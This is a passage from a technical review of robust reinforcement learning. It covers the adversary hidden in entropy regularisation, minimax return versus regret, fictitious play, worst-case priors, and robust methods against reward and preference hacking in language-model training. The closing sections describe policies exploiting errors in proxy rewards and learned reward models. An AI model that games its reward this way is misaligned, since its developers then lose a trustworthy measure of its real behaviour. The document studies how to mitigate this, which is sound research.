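The guarantee of 2.31 is higher than either of the original rewards, which is possible only because the original reward function isn't in the robust set. With discrete actions, q(a) is at most 1, so −log q(a) is never negative and every reward function in the set is at least as high as r for every action. Under r itself, the policy earns 1.73, less than its supposed guarantee and less than the 2 it would earn by always pulling the first arm. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, a revision of the work, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) warn that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on.

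(Continuous actions are different, because a probability density can exceed 1. If q spreads evenly over an interval of length 0.1, its density is 10 and the adversary lowers the reward there by 2.3. The 2019 appendix overlooks this when it describes every reward in the set as higher than r.)

A more practical problem is that r and α determine the robust set, so the designer can't choose its members. In the two-armed example, a designer might suspect that the rewards are 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. The robust set doesn't contain those rewards, because they lower the first arm's reward. The set also doesn't link rewards across states. A passenger who values comfort does so on every stretch of road, but the adversary can pick q separately in each state, so the set contains rewards that no passenger would have.

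### What the temperature does

One might expect more entropy to make a policy more robust, but Eysenbach and Levine find that it shrinks the robust set. For the comparison they add every reward that is higher than some member of the set, which can't lower the worst case. The enlarged set contains the rewards r + u with u ≥ 0 and, in every state,

the sum over a of exp(−u(a)/α) ≤ 1.

With two arms, an adversary that raises both rewards equally must raise them by at least α log 2, which is 0.69 at α = 1 and 1.39 at α = 2. Raising the temperature α removes more of the rewards close to r from the adversary's set and adds none. As α falls towards zero, the set grows to include every reward at least as high as r. The worst of those is r itself, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

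Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, reach the opposite conclusion by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from a uniform policy. With n actions, the KL divergence from the uniform policy is log n − H(π), so the two objectives differ by α log n per step. This constant doesn't affect the optimal policy if every episode has the same length, but it lowers every reward in the robust set by α log n. The shifted set contains r, allows some rewards to fall, and grows as α rises.

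For the two-armed example, the numbers are:

| Temperature α | Probability of first arm | Return under r | Guarantee, entropy bonus | Guarantee, KL penalty | Largest cut to one arm, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 2.95 | 1.56 | 1.39 |

Each row describes one policy, so the disagreement is only about where to put a constant. The KL version is easier to interpret because its guarantee covers the original reward. It also shows that a higher temperature protects against larger changes but lowers both the guarantee and the return under r.

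In the 2021 theorem, the adversary has a budget ε, averaged over the states that the policy visits. According to the theorem, the worst case equals the entropy-regularised objective for some positive ε, but the two are equal only when ε = 0. A positive budget lets the adversary reduce the return by exactly ε but doesn't change the optimal policy. In a one-step task at α = 1, a budget of log n gives the shifted set of Brekelmans and colleagues.

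### Fitting the designer's own reward set

Eysenbach and Levine show that, given a reward set, there is a reward function r whose entropy-regularised solution is minimax for that set. This function is r = log π*, where π* is a minimax policy. In the earlier example with arms A and B, r is log 1/4 = −1.39 for A and log 3/4 = −0.29 for B. Training on it with α = 1 gives back the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4.

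This is circular, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge, because the designer needs the minimax policy to write down the reward. A smaller problem is that a finite r can only approximate the minimax policy when that policy is deterministic, as in the 21-armed bandit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Their lower-bound method avoids the circularity by looking for a reward function r* whose enlarged robust set contains all the designer's candidates. The condition for every candidate ri and every state s is

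the sum over a of exp(r*(s, a) − ri(s, a)) ≤ 1.

Any policy's entropy-regularised objective under r* is then a lower bound on its worst-case return over the candidates. The method maximises this bound by alternating between two steps. One step fixes the policy and finds the best r*, which is a convex problem that splits into a separate problem for each state. The other fixes r* and finds the best policy by ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

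For arms A and B, the best r* is −0.44 for A and −0.03 for B. The resulting policy pulls A 40% of the time, so it guarantees 0.60 instead of the minimax 0.75. The bound is only 0.48.

Part of this loss comes from the units. Multiplying every candidate reward by 0.1 doesn't change the minimax policy, but the lower-bound method now pulls A 27% of the time and guarantees 0.73 in the original units. In a bandit, the method chooses the policy that maximises the smallest value, over the candidates, of

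−log(the average of exp(−ri(a)) over the policy's actions).

This is less than the expected reward whenever the arms that the policy pulls pay different amounts. Scaling the rewards down makes the difference negligible relative to the rewards, which brings the policy arbitrarily close to minimax.

Longer tasks have another source of loss, which rescaling doesn't fix. The condition on r* applies to each state separately, so the bound allows for an adversary that switches candidates between states. Suppose every route passes through the same ten states, and candidate i subtracts 1 in state i only. Every policy loses 1 under every candidate, but the bound assumes a loss of 10. This overestimate doesn't affect the choice of route here because it is the same for every route. When it differs between routes, the method could choose the wrong one.

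### Two bandit experiments against fictitious play

Eysenbach and Levine's first experiment used ten bandits with five arms each. They drew each arm's mean reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and added noise of the same variance to every pull. The entropy method estimated the means from its own pulls and chose arms with probability proportional to the exponential of the estimates. Fictitious play also used only the rewards it observed, and its adversary chose from the robust set.

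The score was the policy's worst-case return over the robust set, as a fraction of the best possible. The entropy method converged to the optimum. Fictitious play failed when given only the chosen arm's noisy reward, but a version given noisy rewards for all five arms was competitive.

This is weak evidence against fictitious play in the reward game. The version that failed had to discover the rewards while playing, whereas a designer with a list of candidates can calculate every arm's average reward. The entropy method also had an advantage because the score was exactly the objective it maximises.

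The reward set in this test is infinite and unbounded, so neither Robinson's theorem for finite games nor Danskin's extension to compact sets covers it, and fictitious play can go wrong. Suppose it starts by pulling the first of two arms. The adversary then does best by making q put as much probability as possible on that arm, which drives the second arm's reward towards infinity. One such reward can dominate the average from then on, so that the policy player pulls the second arm in every later round. The full-information version did well, so the program presumably avoids this, perhaps by starting with a policy that gives every arm some probability.

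The second experiment is closer to the designer's problem. Eysenbach and Levine used ten bandits, each with five arms and five candidate rewards. They drew the rewards from a normal distribution and shifted them to make them positive. Both fictitious play and the lower-bound method had access to the full reward functions. Robinson's theorem applies to these finite games, so Eysenbach and Levine took the value that fictitious play reached as the optimum.

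| Method | Average worst-case return, as a fraction of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 1 (by definition) |
| Lower-bound method | 0.91 |
| Every arm with equal probability | 0.60 |
| Best arm for the lowest reward that any candidate gives it | 0.56 |

The fractions depend on the shift, because adding a large constant to every reward would push them all towards 1. The gap between the uniform policy and the optimum is a more informative measure, and the lower-bound method closed about three quarters of it. The weakest baseline replaces each arm's reward with its minimum over the candidates. This minimum is 0 for both arms A and B, so the baseline treats them as identical and doesn't capture the benefit of mixing them.

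Eysenbach and Levine suggest that the lower-bound method may be easier to implement than fictitious play. In a five-by-five game neither is necessary, since a linear program gives the exact answer almost instantly. An approximation would be more useful in a large task, but they tested the lower-bound method only on bandits.

The 2021 paper does include larger tasks, but it again uses the entropy method's own robust set. On four simulated control problems, Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy training with ordinary policy-gradient training and a method they call fictitious play. Only maximum-entropy training did well on the worst-case reward, which is its own training objective. They describe their fictitious play as choosing an adversarial reward for each update of the value estimates and mention no averaging over past choices, so the result is weak evidence about Brown's algorithm.

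### Other regularisers as adversaries

Entropy is one of many regularisers with a hidden adversary. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general version for any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure. The best value of such an objective equals

min over r′ of (the best return under r′ + a penalty that depends on r′).

The objective determines how the adversary is penalised. For the KL version of entropy regularisation, the penalty rises exponentially as the adversary cuts rewards below r, so it is slight for small cuts but prohibitive for large ones. The same theorem covers imitation learning, where the adversary is penalised for assigning low rewards to what an expert did.

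Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward. For entropy regularisation, this means less than it seems to, because every policy earns the same under that reward. The worst reward has the form

r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (the expected value of V at the next state)

for some function V of the state. Along any path these terms cancel, apart from the value at the start. A designer who computed r′ and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on it could therefore get any policy at all, the same failure as training one last best response in the two-arm example.

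Brekelmans and colleagues use this indifference to test whether a policy is optimal. In a small grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water, they calculated how the adversary changed the reward for each action. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The changes made all actions equally good in every state, which confirmed that the regularised policies were optimal.

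Experiments by Husain and colleagues show that the temperature needs tuning. They trained soft actor-critic, a common maximum-entropy algorithm, on distorted rewards for a pendulum and a simulated running robot, then measured its return under the true rewards. Some entropy improved the return on both tasks, but too much reduced it. The distortion was a random bonus of about 5 or 3 wherever the true reward was low, so the experiments test one kind of reward error, not the worst case.

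A designer can partly control the robust set by penalising divergence from a chosen reference policy instead of the uniform one. In the framework of Brekelmans and colleagues, the adversary can cut an action's reward by at most α log(1/π0(a | s)), where π0 is the reference policy. Giving an action a lower reference probability therefore allows for a larger error in its reward, but it still doesn't link the errors in different states.

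*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the other direction, deriving a regulariser from a chosen set of reward errors. The regulariser is the set's support function, which here means the most that any error in the set can reduce the policy's reward. The paper concludes that policy iteration, a standard planning method, converges as fast on these robust problems as on ordinary ones.

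A short list of candidates loses this advantage. Policy iteration improves the policy state by state, so it needs a penalty that splits into one term per state. With a list of candidates, the same reward function has to hold in every state, and the penalty doesn't split. If r̄ is the average of the candidates, the regularised objective is

J(π, r̄) − max over i of (J(π, r̄) − J(π, ri)) = min over i of J(π, ri),

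which is the original minimax problem.

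## Is the worst case over reward functions the right target?

Every algorithm so far takes the reward set as given. If the set is badly chosen, or its members are in incompatible units, the minimax policy can be useless even when an algorithm finds it exactly.

### What the adversary may choose

Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that an adversary with no restrictions can set every reward to zero. Every policy then has the same worst case, so maximising it doesn't help choose between policies. Including one all-zero reward function among the candidates is enough to cause this. Suppose the two-arm example has a third reward function, r3, that assigns a reward of 0 to both arms. Every policy's worst-case return is then 0, so every policy is minimax. Fictitious play could stop after one round, because if the prior player responds to arm A with r3, no policy can get a return above 0 and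 the equilibrium gap is already zero.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the game to an agent with unknown partners. It requires that at least two policies earn different returns in every case on the list, and concludes that the adversary can then no longer minimise the return trivially. But this condition still admits candidates for which the choice of policy barely changes the return. If r3 pays 0.1 for arm A and 0 for arm B, the minimax policy pulls A ten times out of eleven instead of once in four. This raises its return under r3 by less than 0.07 and lowers its return under r2 from 0.75 to 0.09.

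A designer who writes a short list by hand can leave such candidates out. The risk of including them is greater when a rule generates the set and nobody inspects its members.

### Constants and scale

Adding a constant to the return under one candidate reward function does not change the ranking of policies under that candidate. A passenger who gets one extra point per trip, however the car drives, still wants the same driving. (A constant added at every step can change the ranking if the policy affects how long the episode lasts.) But adding a constant to the return under one candidate does change the minimax policy. If we add c to r1, the policy that pulls A with probability p earns 3p + c under r1 and 1 − p under r2. For c between −3 and 1, the minimax policy makes these returns equal, so p = (1 − c)/4.

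| Constant added to r1 | Minimax probability of A | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

One can therefore justify any mixture of the two arms by choosing the right constant. Rescaling r1 also changes the answer, as the formula p = b/(a + b) showed.

This objection does not apply if returns measure something real, such as money or injuries. Zero then means the same thing under every candidate reward function, and it is natural to want a floor on the return. Villin and colleagues recommend using worst-case return when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, and give surgery as an example.

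### Minimax regret

When the numbers have no common zero, the designer can use regret instead. A policy's regret under ri is

Vi − J(π, ri),

where Vi is the highest return that any policy earns under ri. The minimax regret policy makes the largest regret over the candidates as small as possible. Adding a constant to ri raises both terms equally, so the regret stays the same. A reward of zero everywhere gives every policy zero regret and drops out of the problem. The candidate that pays 0.1 for arm A drops out too, because no policy's regret under it exceeds 0.1.

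In the two-arm example, V1 is 3 and V2 is 1, so the regrets are 3(1 − p) and p. They are equal at p = 3/4.

| Policy | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax return, p = 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret, p = 3/4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Fictitious play needs only a small change to handle regret. The designer first trains one policy on each candidate alone to find V1, ..., Vk, which takes k extra training runs. The prior player then picks the candidate with the largest regret instead of the lowest return. The policy player's step doesn't change, because subtracting a constant from a candidate's returns doesn't affect which policy is best under a given prior. The game is still a finite table, with each column shifted by a constant, so Robinson's theorem applies. If the policy player starts with arm A, the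 prior player picks r2, r1 and r1, the policy player answers with B, A and A, and after four rounds the average policy pulls A three quarters of the time.

The least favourable prior here puts probability 1/4 on r1 for both targets, so the designer can't tell from the prior whether to pull A a quarter or three quarters of the time. Only the average policy contains that information, which is another reason not to replace it with a final best response.

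Regret still depends on scale, but in the opposite direction from return. If arm A yields a only under r1 and arm B yields b only under r2, the minimax regret policy pulls A with probability a/(a + b). With b = 1, raising a from 3 to 9 moves this probability from 3/4 to 9/10, whereas the minimax return policy's probability falls from 1/4 to 1/10. Dividing each candidate's returns by their range makes both policies pull A with probability 1/2, but it treats a passenger with a mild preference the same as one with a strong preference.

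Regret also depends on options that the policy never uses. Suppose we add an arm C with reward −10 under r1 and 2 under r2. Neither minimax policy ever pulls C, and the minimax return policy is unchanged. But C raises V2 from 1 to 2, which moves the minimax regret policy from p = 3/4 to p = 1/2. This shift is hard to defend if C is a manoeuvre that no sensible driver would attempt.

Errors in the extra training runs also affect the resulting policy. If the run on r1 reaches a value of 2 instead of 3, the prior player underestimates the regret under r1, and the average policy settles at p = 1/2, where its true worst-case regret is 1.5. If a later policy beats the recorded Vi, the designer can raise Vi to match.

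### Worst-case priors over dynamics

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse regret for a related game in which the agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics. The adversary's prior is over whole Markov decision processes, and the policy may use everything it has observed in the episode. They distinguish between three quantities:

- **Regret** is the shortfall from the best policy for the true process.
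- **Bayesian regret** is the average of that shortfall under a prior.
- **Bayes-optimal regret** is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows only the prior.

In the two-arm example, arm B has a regret of 3 under r1 and 0 under r2, so its Bayesian regret under an even prior is 1.5. Its Bayes-optimal regret is only 1, because arm B earns 0.5 on average and the best response, arm A, earns 1.5. The remaining 0.5 is arm A's Bayesian regret, which no policy can avoid without learning the true reward.

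If the adversary sees the policy first, it chooses a single process, and all three have the same worst case. The order of moves matters for Bayes-optimal regret, though. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the games over return and Bayesian regret have a value when the set of processes, the states, the actions and the horizon are all finite. The game over Bayes-optimal regret has no value if two processes share no optimal policy, so fictitious play would have no equilibrium to approach. In the two-arm example, a learner who knows the prior can always reduce this regret to 0, but one who commits first can only guarantee that it is at most 3/4. It is still open whether the games over return and Bayesian regret have a value for continuous families of priors.

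One of the two proposed algorithms, gradient descent-ascent, takes a small step for both the policy and the prior in each iteration, then returns a random policy and prior from the run. With finitely many processes and a table of softmax action probabilities, it gets within ε of a stationary point, but with noisy gradients the bound on the number of iterations grows like 1/ε⁸.

The cutting-plane method searches over priors instead. It keeps a set of candidates for the least favourable prior, finds the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior near the centre of the set, and discards the side where that policy's regret is lower. In the two-arm example it would start at an even prior, where the best response is arm A. Arm A's regret falls as r1 becomes more likely, so the method discards every prior that puts more than 1/2 on r1. The centre of the remaining set puts 1/4 on r1, which is the least favourable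 prior.

Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. With 18 candidate rewards, shrinking the set tenfold in every direction would take about 97 training runs if it shrinks evenly. At a rate of 1/√t, fictitious play needs a hundred times as many rounds to make the gap ten times smaller. The designer would still have to mix the best responses on either side of the final prior.

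The experiments compare worst-case priors with uniform ones. For a two-armed bandit with unknown winning probabilities and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior found was roughly Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which is close to uniform but gives somewhat more weight to very good and very bad arms. On five sets of 16 random processes, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best response to a uniform prior. The minimax policy minimises worst-case regret by definition, so only the size of that advantage is informative.

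Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a harder test on an infinite set of processes with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, a setting that the theoretical guarantees don't cover. They evaluated the policies under six priors, including one concentrated on a standard test problem, and judged the minimax policy the most robust overall.

### Adversarial priors over partners

Villin and colleagues extend this approach to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. Each partner changes both the dynamics and the rewards the agent experiences. The adversary chooses a prior over a list of training partners, which includes a copy of the agent, and the agent and adversary learn by gradient descent-ascent.

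Villin and colleagues compared training for worst-case return with training for regret in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with nine fixed partner strategies, where they could compute every gradient exactly. Training for worst-case return raised the lowest return from 2.00 under a uniform prior to 3.00, but it also raised the worst regret from 4.97 to 9.00. Training for regret lowered the worst regret to 3.79 and gave a lowest return of 2.26. The policy trained for worst-case return mostly defects. Two players who always defect earn 3 each, while two who always cooperate earn 12 each, which would explain the regret of 9. Villin and colleagues observe that the adversary kept pairing this policy with a partner that always defects, so the policy never learned how to respond to cooperation.

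The larger test was a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Each agent trained for 40 million steps. The scores are averages over two kitchens and three random seeds.

| Partners during training | Average return, training partners | Worst return, training partners | Worst regret, training partners | Worst return, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
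| Adversarial prior, return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 266.0 | 66.0 |
| Adversarial prior, regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 230.7 | 65.1 |
| Uniform prior | 209.7 | 96.8 | 357.6 | 33.6 |
| Past versions of the agent (fictitious play) | 129.9 | 0.2 | 483.5 | 16.7 |
| Current copy of the agent (self-play) | 124.8 | 15.7 | 460.8 | 6.7 |

In this experiment, "fictitious play" means that the agent practises only with its own past versions, never with the partners on the list. Its poor result is therefore not evidence for or against Brown's procedure with a prior player.

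The comparison with the uniform prior is also hard to interpret. A policy trained to its optimum under that prior must have the highest average over the training partners, yet the adversarially trained policy beat the uniform-prior policy on this average by 57 points, so the uniform run fell well short of its optimum. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting prior acts as a curriculum, so some of the gain probably comes from better learning rather than a better target.

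Computing regret required a separate run of 10 million steps to estimate each Vi. With ten partners and the agent's own copy, that makes 110 million steps per kitchen, nearly three times the number used to train the policy. Villin and colleagues think errors in these estimates may be why the regret version did worse.

The fall from 225.3 to 66.0 with new partners shows how much the guarantee depends on the list of training partners. If every real partner is within ε of a training partner, the guaranteed return provably falls by at most εT²/2 times the largest reward per step, where T is the number of steps. The test strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma were within 0.5 of the training ones, so the bound allows a loss of 11.25, but the measured minimum stayed at 3.00. The reward game has a tighter bound because the dynamics don't change. If the true reward is within ε of some candidate at every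 step, the guaranteed return falls by at most εT.

### When the agent can observe its rewards

The choice between return and regret matters more when the policy cannot observe its rewards. In the ten-pull version of the two-arm example, observing the rewards raises the guaranteed total from 7.5 to 10, but it changes regret much more. If the policy cannot observe them, its lowest possible worst-case regret is 7.5. If it can, only the first pull can be wrong, and opening with A three quarters of the time limits the regret to 0.75, however long the episode lasts. The minimax return policy always opens with B, so the policies for the two targets differ on one pull instead of ten.

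A car would fall somewhere between these cases, since a passenger's complaint is only a noisy signal of the reward.

The policy player's step is harder when the policy can observe rewards during an episode. Under an even prior, training on the average reward produces a policy that always pulls A and earns 15 on average over ten pulls. A policy that starts with A and switches to B if it gets nothing earns 19.5 on average. To find it, the designer has to draw one candidate reward function per episode and give the policy a memory. Villin and colleagues use recurrent networks for this in the cooking game. The prior player still only has to compare k returns, and the game remains finite if episodes have a fixed length, so fictitious play applies in principle. But the number of adaptive policies grows exponentially with episode length, and Kleine Buening and colleagues computed exact best responses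 only for five-step episodes.

### Building the set from evidence

The designer can also use data to restrict the adversary. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014), a forerunner of the work on worst-case priors, allows only priors under which the expected value of some statistic matches its observed value. Suppose that arm A's reward has averaged 1.5 over many passengers in the two-arm example. Then 3x must equal 1.5, so the adversary can only choose the prior x = 1/2. With 18 candidates, one such average removes only one of the prior's 17 dimensions, and the adversary's step becomes a small linear program.

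They solve the game with multiplicative weights over policies and say they know of no useful procedure for large problems. They also cite Vrieze and Tijs (1982), who showed that fictitious play still reaches the value of the game when the designer has only estimates of the payoffs, if those estimates converge to the true payoffs.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from a proxy, a reward function the designer can write down but doesn't fully trust. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some reference policy. The reward set contains every function that has a given correlation κ with the proxy over the states and actions the reference policy visits. These functions all have the same mean and spread under the reference policy, which fixes their additive constants and scale.

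The adversary's best choice has a closed form. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let D be its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how differently the two distribute their visits. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the worst-case improvement over the reference policy is

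κP − √(1 − κ²) × √(D − P²).

The true reward consists of a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The adversary chooses the unrelated part to penalise changes in behaviour that the proxy doesn't explain. For example, suppose the reference policy pulls four arms equally often, the proxy is 1 for arms 1 and 2 and −1 for arms 3 and 4, and κ is 0.6. Always pulling arm 1 gives P = 1 and D = 3, so the policy could end up 0.53 below the reference. Pulling arms 1 and 2 half the time each gives P = 1 and D = 1, which guarantees an improvement of 0.6 over the reference. The robust policy therefore spreads its choices over arms with equal proxy reward.

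Fixing the scale this way makes the answer depend on the reference policy. If we rescale r1 and r2 from the two-arm example like this, the minimax policy is the reference policy itself, as long as that policy uses both arms, because any shift towards one arm lowers the expected reward under one of the two reward functions.

The paper tests the method on simulated traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring, tomato watering and language-model training. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. The baseline, ORPO, trains on the proxy with a penalty for visits that differ from the reference policy's. The robust policies had higher worst-case returns than ORPO, as expected, since they were trained for that. For a fairer test, the paper drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range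 of correlations, the robust policies had higher average returns that varied less.

A second version allows only reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, to avoid implausible worst cases. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation used features absent from training, while the general version still performed well.

Two difficulties remain. The adversary can assign arbitrarily low rewards wherever the reference policy never goes, so the paper excludes trajectories that go there from its evaluation and reports their frequency separately. The designer also has to choose κ, and the paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to do so. It uses a grid search, which gives values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the task.

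### Learning from human feedback

Developers often train language models using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons between pairs of responses. The reward model is unreliable for responses unlike those in its data, and further training tends to exploit its errors.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, set up a game between a policy and a preference player that shifts the estimated preferences against the policy's current responses. Both learn by gradient steps. They found that earlier pessimistic methods can fail when the data has systematic gaps, so they compare the policy only with other policies whose responses the data covers. This limits the adversary much like leaving implausible reward functions off a list of candidates.

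The experiments tested the method on summarising documents and training a helpful assistant. Quality rose quickly and did not fall with further training, whereas standard methods either degraded or needed a penalty so strong that it limited their improvement. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the outputs, so the results show agreement with that model's preferences and only indirectly with people's.

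Pessimism about returns can also do harm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares worst-case return with worst-case regret for the same reward set. For each prompt, the adversary can change the learned rewards of all responses by a total of at most δ. It lowers the return most by cutting the reward of the most probable response. It can raise the regret by adding all of δ to the reward of one response that has a high learned reward but too little probability under the policy.

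For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, with learned rewards of 1 and 0. If δ is below 1, the worst-case return and worst-case regret policies both always choose the response with the higher learned reward. Once δ exceeds 1, the worst-case return policy jumps to choosing each response half the time, regardless of the learned ranking. The worst-case regret policy chooses the higher-scored response with probability (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is 3/4 at δ = 2 and falls gradually towards 1/2 as δ grows.

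Regret also suits this kind of reward model because the usual formula for fitting comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards, so the data doesn't determine a zero point, which regret doesn't need. Regret is much easier to compute here than in the cooking game, because the adversary's choice has a closed form and the training algorithm estimates the correction from sampled responses, without a separate training run for each candidate. But as with the entropy-based robust set, the adversary can choose different errors for every prompt, even if no single person's preferences would fit them all.

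Wang and colleagues measured the results with a "gold" reward that the policies never trained on. The table gives each method's highest score during training. PPO and GRPO are standard policy-gradient methods with no adversary.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 |

On this benchmark, guarding against the lowest return did worse than not guarding against reward errors at all. These are peak scores, though, and a designer without a gold reward would not know when to stop training to reach them.
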